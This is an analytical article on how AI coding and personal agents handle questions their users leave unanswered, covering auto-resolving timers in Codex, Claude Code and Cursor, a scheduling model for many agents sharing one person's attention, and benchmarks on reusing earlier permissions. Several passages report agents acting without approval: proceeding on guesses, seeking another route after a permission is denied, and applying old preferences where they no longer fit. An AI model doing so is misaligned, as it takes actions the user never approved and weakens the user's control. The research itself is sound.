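OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documents the interface through which editors and other programs run Codex. The interface includes an experimental request for asking the user one to three short questions, with the option of a free-form answer. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) explains how some of these questions get a time limit. Mercer is a pen name for the developer-tools team at Aident, which sells connections between agents and other software.

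According to Mercer's summary of OpenAI's documentation, the model can set a time limit in milliseconds when it writes a question, using an optional field called `autoResolutionMs`. Once that time has passed, the client (the program that displays the question) may resolve it. A question without this field has no such limit. Mercer describes a typical case in Codex's Plan mode, where the user sees a countdown and Codex selects an answer after 60 seconds.

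The word "may" means that the client can enforce or ignore the time limit the model proposes. Two editors that run the same version of Codex could therefore treat the same question differently. The user has no official setting for the time limit or its enforcement.

According to Mercer, a request for a setting to disable the timer was still open on OpenAI's issue tracker as of 31 July 2026. One commenter in the discussion with Thariq claimed that OpenAI had refused to let users turn off a 60-second limit, and that some users had modified Codex's open-source code to do it themselves.

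Mercer recommends two workarounds. The simpler one is a standing instruction that tells Codex not to set the field. Some users say this works, but others still see the countdown, because the model may not follow the instruction. The more dependable workaround is a hook, a small script that automatically deletes the field before the question reaches the client. Disabling the question tool would be worse for most users, because Codex might then guess instead of asking.

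OpenAI's developers had already changed Codex's question dialog in January to prevent "silent auto-selection" and make unanswered questions stand out, according to a copy of Codex's development log, *Commit graph* (2026). A timer that selects an answer can again leave the user with an option they never chose, although the countdown gives anyone at the screen some warning.

Letting the model set the time limit has an advantage over a single rule because the limit can suit the question. The model could give the user one minute to choose a file name and unlimited time to decide whether to delete a database. The weakness is that the same model that needs help with the task also judges how serious the question is. If it fails to detect that a folder contains the only copy of something, it will underestimate the need both to ask and to wait. A minimum wait set by the user would limit the damage,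 because the model could extend it but not shorten it.

### The timers compared

| | Claude Code, 1 to 3 July | Claude Code since 3 July | Cursor, from users' reports | Codex, as of 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 seconds | Unlimited unless the user chooses 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes | Set by Cursor; users asked for longer | Set by the model; 60 seconds in the reported cases |
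| Default action | Submit partial answers and let the model judge the rest | Wait; if the user has set a timer, submit the current selection | Continue on the model's defaults | The client may select an answer |
| Visibility | Countdown in the last 20 seconds; no changelog entry | In the release notes and the settings menu | Half-typed answers could disappear | Countdown |
| User control | An undocumented variable | A menu setting, off by default | No off switch, according to users | No official setting; users add an instruction or a hook |
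| What the model receives | Notice that the user may be away, with an instruction to proceed | The current selection, if there is one | The same text as for a skipped question | A resolved question |

A countdown warns only people who are looking at the screen, and they need a time limit least. A button to stop it would help them more than pressure to hurry. Users who will be away need to know about the limit before they leave, through a changelog, a setting or a notice at the start of a long job.

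Claude Code's original message to the model was more accurate than Cursor's, because it reported that nobody had responded and that the user might be away. But it also instructed the model to proceed. A program can report the silence without giving that instruction. For example, it could report that the user answered the first question but not the second, and tell the model to continue with any work that does not depend on the second answer. This would separate the decisions the user had made from those still open.

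If the program records "production" as the user's answer when a timer made the choice, the model or a person reading the log may rely on that error hours later. The program should therefore label any choice made by a timer. AutoSwarm avoids the problem by carrying an unanswered question forward as a known limitation. Anthropic already distinguishes the user's own answers from other input. Its notes for version 2.1.198 state that a message from one agent to another never counts as the user's approval. In November, Anthropic also stopped a type of hook from replacing the user's answer to a question in some cloud sessions, so that the model reads the original.

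### Timers when nobody is there

Thariq wanted to solve a real problem. One user replied that they had left Claude working on a project that should have run for hours, and returned to find that it had asked a question near the start and done nothing since. If a question comes up ten minutes into an eight-hour night, a one-minute timer reduces the time lost from seven hours and fifty minutes to one minute.

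A wrong guess may also do little harm, because programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files and can discard a night's work on the wrong design. Suppose a right guess saves the user eight hours and a wrong one takes an hour to find and discard. By LookOut's formula, the agent should continue if its guess has more than a one-in-nine chance of being right. If a wrong guess would instead overwrite customer records and take 72 hours to repair, the threshold rises to nine in ten. Yet the second question may look just as harmless on the screen, and the same timer applies to both.

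The chance of a wrong guess also grows over a long job. If an agent meets five separate questions in one night and guesses each correctly 80% of the time, it gets all five right on only about 33% of nights. Later work may depend on an early mistake, so the user may have to discard that work too. An agent that continues without an answer should therefore list its guesses, earliest first, so that the user doesn't have to find them by reading the code.

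Waiting is a better choice if the user can learn about the question in time. Anthropic's *settings reference* describes an option that sends a notification to the user's phone when a question or permission request is waiting. For a session on the user's own computer, the option works only while Claude Code's remote-control feature is connected. If such a notification had reached the users whose jobs stalled, some could have answered within minutes and would not have needed a timer.

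Anthropic also lets programs that run Claude Code for other people save the session, shut down and resume when the answer arrives, so they don't have to keep a process running while they wait. This uses fewer computing resources, but the job is still late.

An agent can sometimes avoid asking a question by making its action easier to reverse. In the same release as the undisclosed timer, Anthropic announced that background agents that finish work in a separate copy of the code would no longer stop to ask what to do with the changes. They now upload the changes and open a draft pull request, a proposal to add them to the main project. The user can read it later and reject it. Uploading still makes the code visible to colleagues, so this works better for teams that expect such drafts than for projects that should stay private.

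An unattended agent can treat an unanswered permission request as a refusal. A setting that Anthropic added on 6 November denies any action that would otherwise wait for the user's permission, and the agent continues its turn. The agent may then fail to finish the job, or it may look for another way to reach the same result, so the user's rules need to cover the alternatives too.

Users can also give instructions before they leave. One person told Thariq they got good results by telling the agent something like "I'm going to go make dinner" and giving it two hours of work to do in the meantime. Mercer suggests a more precise instruction for Codex to follow if the user is unavailable. For research that only reads files, it should take the narrowest option, but it should stop before it deletes anything, spends money, contacts anyone or extends the task.

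Claude Code's opt-in timer is a much cruder instruction because it applies to every question alike. A user who selects "10 minutes" has agreed in advance that the agent may continue after ten minutes of silence, which is a clear improvement on the 1 July version. But the user may have been thinking of questions about file names and color schemes, and the timer also lets the agent continue when it has asked whether to use staging or production.

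## One person answering many agents: a 2026 scheduling model

A user who runs four coding agents can receive four questions within a minute. While the user answers one, the other three agents wait. The calculations in LookOut and the Electric Elves cover only one agent's question at a time, so they do not account for this waiting. Wang and colleagues treat the user's attention as a resource that several agents share, and work out how to schedule it.

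Most people do not yet work this way. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI analysis of Codex usage, counted how many agents each user ran at once during a week of June 2026. About 64% of personal-account users and 67% of business-account users never ran two at once, and most of the others never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's own employees, who have no usage limits, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point that week. Toolmakers are preparing for more people to work this way. Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) introduces a screen from which one person can manage all their Claude Code sessions.

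### The model and its costs

Wang and colleagues use the example of a procurement manager who has one agent for each purchase. Each agent needs to know the longest delivery time the manager will accept, which may or may not be in the records of earlier orders. It can extract the suppliers' prices and calculate total costs without knowing this limit. A purchase is complete when the agent has finished that work and knows the limit.

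Time runs in periods, each long enough for one search of the records or one unit of independent work, but not both. In each period, the manager is available with the same probability and can answer at most one question. A question stays open until the manager answers it or the agent finds the fact itself and withdraws the question. Meanwhile, the agent can keep working or searching. One central controller makes all the choices, including which open question the manager answers next.

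The controller tries to minimize the expected total of four costs:

- **Delay** costs $w$ for every period in which a task is unfinished, with a higher $w$ for a more urgent task.
- **Searching** costs $c$ per attempt, for computing and tool use.
- **Notification** costs $\kappa$ when an agent submits a question.
- **Answering** costs $\eta$ when the manager replies.

A withdrawn question incurs the notification cost but not the answering cost. The model takes all four as given, although the measured time lost to an interruption ranges from under a second to many minutes.

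### When to stop searching

Let $p$ be the probability that the fact is on record, and $\alpha$ the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Out of 100 missing facts, 60 are on record, and the first search finds 30 of them. That leaves 70 facts, of which 30 are on record, and the second search finds 15, or 21% of the 70. The third search finds 7.5 of the remaining 55, or 14%, and the fourth finds 8% of what is left. The success rate falls because each failed search makes it more likely that the fact is not on record.

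For an agent that has finished its independent work, the best plan depends only on how many searches have failed. Wang and colleagues prove that it has two thresholds, one for when to ask and one for when to stop searching after asking. If $a$ is the probability that the manager is available in a period, an agent with an open question should search while the manager is away as long as

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c.$$

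A successful search saves the cost of an answer and an average wait of $1/a$ periods. With $w$ and $\eta$ at 1 and $a$ at 0.5, this saving is 3 points. After four failures, the next search has a 4.3% chance of success, so it saves about 0.13 points on average, which is more than its cost, $c$, of 0.1. After five failures, the average saving is only 0.07 points, so the agent should stop searching.

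The threshold for asking also depends on the penalty for notifying the manager. With the same numbers, the agent should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 points or less, after one failure if it is 3, and after three if it is 8. If the penalty is 60 points, the agent should search until six attempts have failed. That is one more failure than an agent with an open question should accept, because an agent that succeeds before asking still avoids the penalty.

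### Why more work can favor asking earlier

An agent with other work to do has a reason to ask the manager instead of searching for the answer itself. It can keep working while the manager answers, but a search takes up a period it could have spent working.

Suppose that $w$, $\kappa$ and $\eta$ all equal 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the fact is on record, and one search is enough to find out. The expected total costs are as follows.

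| Independent work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no work left should search first, and it can still ask if the search fails. An agent with one unit of work left should ask first. If the manager is available, the answer arrives while the agent does its work, and the task takes only one period. If not, the agent searches and withdraws its question if it finds the fact. With the extra unit of work, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

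Asking first has only a tiny advantage in this example, and that advantage disappears if the notification penalty rises from 1 to 1.1. A controller that slightly underestimates how much questions bother the manager would therefore make the wrong choice. But the tendency to ask more is widespread. In further calculations where searches could miss a recorded fact, adding one unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings.

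According to Cursor's *2.4 · Changelog*, its agent can read files, make edits and run commands while waiting for the user to answer a question, then use the answer when it arrives. Cursor describes this on its forum as making progress on the parts of a task that the agent can handle independently. Those parts are known in advance in the scheduling model, but a coding agent has to identify them itself and may have to redo an edit that turns out to depend on the answer.

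The option to withdraw a question can also lead an agent to ask more questions. If the agent in the example could not search after asking, it would do better to search first, with an average penalty of 3.60 points. When it can withdraw the question, it asks at once, and the average penalty falls to 3.55. Finishing sooner saves an average of 0.75 points and searching less saves 0.05, while the extra notifications and answers add 0.75. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against judging an agent only by how rarely it asks.

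### Which question to answer first

The best question for the manager to answer next can depend on which other tasks are waiting. Wang and colleagues prove that, for this reason, a simple controller cannot always find the best order by scoring each question on features of its own task, such as urgency, and having the manager answer the one with the highest score.

The model's example has three purchases with no independent work left. The manager is always available, and one search settles whether a fact is on record. Purchase A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance that its fact is on record. Purchase B has a delay cost of 1 per period and a 10% chance that its fact is on record. Purchase C has a delay cost of 0.5 per period, and only the manager can supply its fact. Searches, notifications and answers cost very little.

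| Purchases waiting | Cost if the manager answers A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B waiting, the manager should answer A because it is urgent. B's agent searches in the meantime and will probably need the manager in the next period, but that delay does little harm. When C is also waiting, answering A first usually leaves two purchases that need the manager. The manager should then answer B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the manager free for C.

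Such reversals are rare. In 3,942 randomly generated three-task cases, adding the third task changed the best order of the other two in 2.0% and changed which question the manager should answer first in only 0.8%. A score could therefore work well in practice. Interactions between agents have a larger effect on how much each agent should search before it takes up the manager's time.

### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

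In principle, the controller could calculate the best plan for every possible situation, but the number of situations grows too quickly as agents are added. Suppose each agent has up to two units of work, makes at most five searches, and has a question that is unasked, open or settled. Each agent can then be in up to 54 states, so four agents can be in about 8.5 million combined states, and twelve agents in about $6 \times 10^{20}$.

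The Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) solves only problems with one or two tasks. Let $V_i$ be the lowest expected cost of task $i$ if it had the manager to itself, and $V_{ij}$ the lowest expected cost of tasks $i$ and $j$ if they shared the manager. The extra cost of sharing is

$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j.$$

PCP estimates the cost of all the unfinished tasks by adding up the individual costs and the extra cost for every pair:

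$$\hat V = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} \Delta_{ij}.$$

In each period, it adds each available plan's immediate loss to the estimated future loss from the situation the plan would lead to. It chooses the plan with the lowest total, observes what happens and repeats the calculation. For the twelve agents above, there are 66 pairs with at most 2,916 states each, or fewer than 200,000 states in total.

Suppose three tasks have delay costs of 4, 2 and 1 points per period, and each needs only facts that the manager alone can supply. The manager is available half the time, so each answer takes two periods on average. If each task had the manager to itself, the delay costs would be 8, 4 and 2 points. When two tasks share the manager, the less urgent one waits two extra periods, which adds 4 points for the two most urgent tasks and 2 for each of the other two pairs. Adding these gives an estimate of 22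 points. The best order has the same total, because the tasks finish after two, four and six periods on average, with delay costs of 8, 8 and 6 points. Notification and answering costs are the same in any order.

PCP is optimal when no more than two facts are still missing, so it is optimal throughout for a user with two agents. When no further search can succeed, so that every missing fact has to come from the manager, PCP's objective value is at most twice the optimum. Wang and colleagues give no such general bound for three or more tasks with useful searches left. They give a test that can bound the error in a particular case, but it takes about as much computation as finding the optimal plan.

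Because PCP calculates extra costs only for pairs, it can miss a shortage of the manager's attention. Suppose twelve agents each have nine periods of work left, and the manager is always available. The manager can easily answer any two questions within nine periods, so every pair's extra cost is zero and PCP estimates the same cost whether the manager answers now or later. If it postponed the questions, most of them would reach the manager too late. In one version of this example, postponing leads to a cost of 163 points, compared with an optimum of 114. PCP therefore has the manager answer a question whenever the estimates are equal, which gives the optimum here.

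### Results on synthetic cases

Wang and colleagues tested PCP on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, small enough to calculate the optimal cost. The cases varied in the amount of independent work, the urgency of the tasks, how often the person was available, and the cost and success of the searches.

The comparison included three common rules. Under Always Ask, agents never search, and the most urgent task's question goes first. Random-order Ask is the same except that the order is random. Under Search Once Then Ask, each agent finishes its independent work, searches once and asks if the search fails. The comparison also included a "singleton" policy, which plans as PCP does but ignores the extra cost of sharing the person.

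| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Largest | Average saving from using PCP instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Singleton | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always Ask | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Search Once Then Ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Random-order Ask | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18% to 31% come mostly from planning each agent's searches and questions well. The singleton policy also does this, and PCP saves only 1.1% more on average. Always Ask is a reasonable rule when the person is always available, with an average cost 6.3% above the optimum, but that gap rises to 60.1% when the person is available in only a quarter of the periods.

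PCP has the largest advantage over the singleton policy when the search cost is high. An agent that considers only its own task may decide that a search isn't worthwhile, even though a successful one would also free the person for other agents. In four-task cases with no independent work and the highest search cost, PCP saved 3.9% on average. At the lowest search cost, it saved almost nothing because agents searched under both policies.

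The advantage also grows with the number of tasks. In simulations with 4 to 48 tasks, PCP's average saving over the singleton policy rose from 2.3% to 12.1%. The optimal cost of the largest cases is unknown, so the results only show that PCP did better than the alternatives. For someone with two or three agents, careful planning for each agent seems to provide most of the benefit. An OpenAI employee with a dozen would have more to gain from coordination.

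PCP needs estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available. The researchers gave it wrong values in 144 four-task cases. Its average cost was at most 0.74% above the optimum, but the worst case was 10.3% above. The worst results came from underestimating the person's availability by 20 percentage points, and in those cases the singleton policy did better than PCP on average. A controller that underestimates availability will presumably make agents search for facts the person could have supplied at once.

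### The procurement study

In a further test, language-model agents carried out procurement tasks. Each agent had four suppliers to choose from and had to pick the cheapest one that could deliver within a time limit it had not been given. The agents used gpt-6.1-sol through Codex, and the policies determined when each agent searched, worked or asked.

Each task had two units of independent work. The agent first picked out the suppliers' current quotes from a list that also contained drafts, outdated quotes and a quote for another purchase, then calculated the total cost of buying from each supplier. A search returned six documents, which included the real time limit only if the search succeeded. The rest were decoys, such as a superseded limit, a draft proposal or a supplier's own recommendation. If the agent asked, a script standing in for the person returned the correct limit whenever the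 person was "available".

Each case had four equally urgent tasks. The fact had a 30% chance of being on record, and if it was, a search found it 80% of the time. The researchers ran ten cases in each of four settings and tested every policy with the same documents, search outcomes and periods of availability. The table gives the average costs.

| Person available | Cost per search | PCP | Singleton | Always Ask | Search Once Then Ask |
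|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

PCP had the lowest average cost in every setting, though it tied with two other policies when the person was always available and the search cost was high. In that setting, all three policies asked every question.

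Coordination made the most difference when the person was seldom available and the penalty for searching was high. A first search succeeds 24% of the time. For a lone agent with no work left, a success saves 4.5 points (4 for the average wait and 0.5 for the answer), so a search saves about 1.1 points on average, less than its 1.5-point penalty. If a second agent is also waiting for the person, a success saves that agent 4 points of delay too. The average saving rises to about 2 points, so the first agent should search. In this setting, agents under the singleton policy never searched and asked all four questions, while agents under PCP averaged 3.6 searches and 3.0 questions per case.

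PCP saved an average of 11.2% over the singleton policy in this setting, with a standard deviation of 27.2% across the ten cases. With so much variation, ten cases alone cannot show that the saving is real. Wang and colleagues also calculated an expected saving of 9.4% from the model, so PCP's advantage does not depend on those ten cases.

The agents extracted quotes, calculated costs and chose suppliers correctly in all 640 tasks, and correctly judged whether each of 367 searches had found the limit. The run therefore followed the model's assumptions exactly. It shows that a current language model can do these tasks reliably when the documents state clearly which limit applies. It does not test the policy on ambiguous records or with a real person, and the agents did not decide when to ask.

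### Silence as delay

In this model, a person who has not answered has just been unavailable so far. They eventually answer every question unless the agent withdraws it. If the person is available in a quarter of the periods, an agent with the only open question expects to wait four periods, and after twenty periods of silence it still expects to wait four more. Anna's agent can't reason this way, because she may have missed its message.

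People also tend to be available in blocks. A manager may be away all night and then answer ten questions over breakfast, but the model allows one answer per period and treats each period as independent of the last. Wang and colleagues note that when people answer in sessions like this, agents should have their questions ready when a session starts.

Agents in the model cannot finish a task by guessing, so they have nothing like the default actions in the Electric Elves or the coding agents' timers. If agents could guess, a lone agent with nothing left to search or do should either guess at once or wait indefinitely, as in the Electric Elves model with a constant reply rate and a steadily growing penalty for waiting. The choice would be harder for an agent whose searches keep failing or whose place in the queue keeps changing. Wang and colleagues suggest letting agents guess at the risk of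 having to redo work, but they leave this for future research.

The model covers clarifying questions, for which a fact in the records is as good as an answer from the user. A permission request would be a task with $p = 0$, unless the records might contain a standing instruction that covers the action.

In the model, the person's answers and the facts that agents find are always correct. In practice, a manager in a hurry may give the wrong delivery limit, and a limit recorded for last year's order may not apply to this one. An agent that searches instead of asking saves the manager's attention only if it can tell whether an old answer still applies.

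## Reusing a user's earlier answers in new situations

If Anna will be on a plane on Thursday, her agent can ask her on Monday about a decision that is likely to come up while she is away. It can also rely on what she decided in similar cases last month. Either way, her earlier answer has to fit the new situation. An agent in the Electric Elves system cancelled a meeting with a director because it applied a rule it had learned from other meetings.

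### Asking while the user is still there

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for information that they will need only after the user has gone offline. Unlike in most tests of asking, the agent can finish its current task without the answer. In the paper's example, a user dislikes crowded or loud events but never mentions this. An agent that remembers only volunteered information later accepts an invitation to a crowded event on the user's behalf, while one that asked about events during an earlier task declines it.

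The ATRBench benchmark has 20 invented users with a total of 284 hidden rules, or about 14 each. The rules cover travel, reservations, shopping, scheduling, office work and messages. For each user, the agent first carries out about 28 everyday tasks while the user is online. The user then goes offline, and the agent gets one task for each of that user's hidden rules. Only the agent's first relevant decision in each task counts, because an absent user could not correct a mistake. A program checks whether that decision follows the rule.

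A language model, GPT-5.4, plays the user during the everyday tasks. It receives the user's background and the current task but not the hidden rules, so it cannot reveal them. When the agent sends a message, a second model checks whether it asks about a lasting preference, and a third checks whether the question matches a hidden rule. If it does, the program inserts a prepared answer; otherwise, the simulated user replies that they have no strong preference. In the later tasks, the agent receives the transcripts of all these sessions, so it does not have to search for the answers.

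The researchers compared four conditions: they gave the agent no instruction about asking, told it that it could ask about lasting preferences, told it to ask one such question per task, or simply gave it the relevant rule. The table shows the percentage of offline tasks that each model handled correctly.

| Model | No instruction | Allowed to ask | Told to ask once per task | Given the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
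| GPT-5.4 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 88.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 15.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.1 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.3 | 19.4 | 25.3 | 93.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 18.2 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0 | 21.2 | 23.9 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 93.0 |

The low scores without an instruction are partly by design, because offline tasks were kept only if a trial agent usually succeeded with the rule and usually failed without it. Asking helped little, which is a more informative result. When the models were free to ask, six of the eight asked about a lasting preference in no more than one task in seven. When told to ask every time, all but MiniMax M2.7 did so, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden rule.

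Claude Opus 4.7, the most successful model in that condition, asked each user about 29 questions and learned roughly two of the 14 rules, which led to about 1.4 more correct decisions per user. At ten seconds per answer, each user would have spent nearly five minutes responding. That might be worthwhile if the two rules applied every week, but ATRBench uses each rule once and does not deduct points for interruptions.

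The seven models that asked regularly applied 70% to 87% of the rules they had learned, so the main difficulty was finding the right question. ATRBench probably makes this harder than it is in practice. A sensible question about a preference that isn't on the user's list counts as a miss, and for 28% of the rules, none of the everyday tasks involved the relevant kind of action. The agent also has no information about later tasks. Anna's agent can see Thursday's meetings in her calendar, so on Wednesday it can ask which of them may move. Wu, Zou and colleagues did not test an agent with that kind of information.

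One of the researchers checked 100 of the rules by hand. In 19 cases, the everyday tasks repeatedly showed the user following the rule, so an agent could have learned it without asking. In eight, the rule did not determine which action was correct. Both flaws would tend to make knowing the rule look less useful than it is.

Only two of ATRBench's 284 rules concern when the agent must get the user's confirmation, so the benchmark mainly tests whether agents learn preferences rather than whether they get permission.

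### When the new case differs from the old ones

In ATRBench, a rule the agent learns always fits the later task, because the researchers wrote the task around the rule. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions about questions that a user's earlier answers did not cover. About 200 people in the United States imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share with other tools, such as passport details with a travel-booking service. They could choose "always" or "never", or say yes or no once and have the assistant ask again next time.

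A language model then predicted each person's decisions on questions it had not seen, using their other answers and the answers of similar people. With no earlier answers from the person, it was right 66.9% of the time, slightly below the 69% it would have scored by predicting "always" for every request. Its accuracy rose to 77.7% with answers about one to four tasks and to 85.1% with the full history. It still predicted permission for 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, which was about 5% of all requests.

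The model's accuracy varied widely between people. For one participant with very consistent answers, it was right 98% of the time. Another participant was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home, but not about finance, shopping or social life. For this person, the model was right 49% of the time, about as good as tossing a coin. The researchers suspect the model assumed that the person's willingness to share in some areas extended to the others.

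*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with preferences about the agent's own behavior, such as how much it should do without asking. The researchers based four simulated users on television characters, disguised so that a model could not recognize them. Each user had 99 sessions with an agent over four simulated months and revealed preferences only by reacting to what the agent did. The researchers then tested whether the agent could choose the right behavior at work and in the user's personal life.

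Without memory of the sessions, the agents chose correctly 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choices. Three systems that searched a store of past messages did no better than agents with no memory. An agent that kept notes in a file and read the whole file each time chose correctly 59.2% of the time. But when a user wanted different behavior at work and at home, the agents got both right in 14.4% of cases with the file and 21.8% without it. There were only 18 such pairs of preferences, so this difference may be due to chance.

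In about a quarter of these cases, an agent with the file applied the preference from one setting to the other. In a personal session, one user had asked the agent to handle one task at a time, and the agent's notes recorded this as a general rule. At work, the same user wanted several topics organised together, but the agent followed the "one at a time" rule in every attempt with three of the four models tested.

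Newer models have similar trouble even when they are given the preference. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the same preference and request in two situations. The preference should have guided the answer in only one of them. For example, a user drinks only hand-poured coffee, but in one situation has just enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 told this user to skip the urn and buy coffee at another shop later.

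When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of cases. Claude Opus 5 wrote suitable answers to both situations in 9.3% of pairs, but chose suitable replies to both from a list in 66.4%. An agent may therefore be able to recognise the right response and still act on an old preference that does not fit.

An agent can also generalize too little from what it knows about a user. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether an agent could infer from a user's choices of cheap restaurants and compact rental cars that they would want an economy flight. Given the user's full history, GPT-5 scored 52.7% when the missing detail had appeared several times before and 21.2% when it had never appeared. A method that wrote down a general preference and checked it against the user's past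 choices raised the second score to 39.9%. However, the benchmark assumes that preferences persist across sessions, so it does not measure how often the method would apply a preference where it no longer fits.

### How much ten approvals prove

Suppose Anna has approved ten requests to move a meeting and refused none. If she objects to a share $q$ of such requests, the chance of ten approvals in a row is $(1-q)^{10}$. That chance is 5% when $q$ is about 26%. At 95% confidence, the ten approvals therefore rule out only objection rates above about 26%. After $n$ approvals without an objection, the limit is

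$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For sixty approvals, this gives about 5%. LookOut's formula gives the objection rate below which the agent should act without asking, which determines how many approvals it needs.

| Harm of a wrong action compared with the benefit of a right one | Highest acceptable objection rate | Approvals needed without an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 66.7% | 3 |
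| 5 times as large | 16.7% | 17 |
| 20 times as large | 4.8% | 62 |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 299 |

This is stricter than maximising expected utility. If an agent starts by assuming that every objection rate is equally likely, then after $n$ approvals it estimates the probability that Anna approves the next request as $(n+1)/(n+2)$. In the third row, an agent using this estimate would act on its own after 20 approvals instead of 62. But the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption, which an agent has little basis for when it knows its user only from a few answers.

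Both calculations assume that the next request resembles the earlier ones. If Anna approved moving the same weekly team meeting sixty times, the agent has learned very little about other meetings. Even with more of these approvals, it could satisfy the 5% limit and still be wrong to move a job interview, which the candidate may have taken a day off work to attend.

### Learning only from answered questions

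The agent learns from the questions Anna answers but applies what it has learned when she does not answer. These two kinds of situations may differ systematically, even if her silence has nothing to do with what she thinks of the request.

Suppose an agent sends Anna 200 requests to move meetings over a year. She is at her desk for 160 of them, answers them all and approves 152, or 95%. She is travelling for the other 40 and does not answer. She would approve only 24 of those, or 60%, because a gap in her calendar on a travel day is often the time she needs to reach the airport. If the agent relies on the 95% approval rate to move meetings whenever she doesn't answer, it will be wrong 40% of the time. Another year of answers from her desk would make the agent more confident in that rate but no more accurate when she is travelling.

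The closest evidence comes from the permission study, in which Wu, Yang and colleagues trained and tested their model only on decisions marked "always" or "never". On average, participants gave these answers to about 45% of requests for data that a task needed. Their other answers applied to that occasion only. The 85.1% accuracy therefore applies only to questions that people were willing to settle permanently. The model may do worse on the rest, because people who ask to be consulted again probably expect their answer to depend on the circumstances.

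But that study had no absent users. In ATRBench the user goes offline, but their rules stay the same, so the benchmark cannot measure a difference between answered and unanswered cases. The size of this bias in real use is unknown.

An agent could start to measure what a user wants while she is silent by keeping her late replies separate from her prompt ones. Suppose Anna lands and answers six questions the agent sent that morning. Those replies show what she wanted during the flight, so they are better evidence for her next flight than answers she gave at her desk, even if there are far more of those. The late replies are still incomplete, because she may ignore questions that no longer matter. Her answers may also change if the agent has already acted, since accepting a moved meeting is easier than moving it back.

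### Limiting what an old answer covers

The agent could store the scope of an answer and the reason for it. For example, it would record that Anna agreed to move this week's team meeting because the client was only in town on Tuesday, rather than just that she agreed to move the meeting. That reason would no longer apply the following week.

Researchers have built ways to record the scope of a permission. For example, *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, lets a user grant access to only the July entries in a calendar. The month limits which entries the agent can see, not how long the permission lasts. Permissions can overlap, so removing one does not always end the access it gave.

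Software that infers how widely a user's earlier answer applies can apply it too broadly. Janus, a system for testing ways to manage agents' permissions, includes an assistant that turns one decision into a wider rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that in its trial with simulated users, a rule that suited one case might not fit a later one.

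None of these studies tested whether storing the user's own reason improves later decisions. Lu and colleagues tested a related instruction, telling models that a preference can be true without applying to the current situation. With this instruction, GPT-6 Astra gave suitable answers to both situations in 26.8% of pairs, up from 17.9% without it. It still used the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs.

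Another remedy is to ask again when something relevant has changed, such as the people attending a meeting, but the change can be hard to notice. Lu and colleagues gave a classifier only the preference and the request, and for 99.4% of pairs of situations it recommended using the preference in both. A check limited to this information would treat two requests to move a meeting as the same, even if the attendees were different. The agent also has to compare the circumstances, including whether the user was at a desk or travelling when they gave the earlier answers.

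Researchers have tested a simpler version, in which the model asks the user whenever it is unsure. In the permission study, accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model decided only the cases it was most confident about, but these were about 26% of requests. The user had to decide the other 74%, which is impossible for someone who is away. A model can also be confident about a case unlike any it has seen, so asking only when confidence is low can miss new situations.

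Permissions could also expire, which would help when a user's preferences change over time. Agents follow changing preferences poorly. In the study by Li and colleagues, agents with the notes file chose correctly both before and after a change in only 25.4% of cases. None of the studies tested expiry dates, and many systems lack a reliable way to withdraw a permission. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others updated their rules from the user's decisions but gave the user no way to prevent or reverse the update.

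Michael and Roesner also examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder once the user had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but reopening an old session restored it. Permissions that end with the session therefore expire only if the user doesn't reopen that session.

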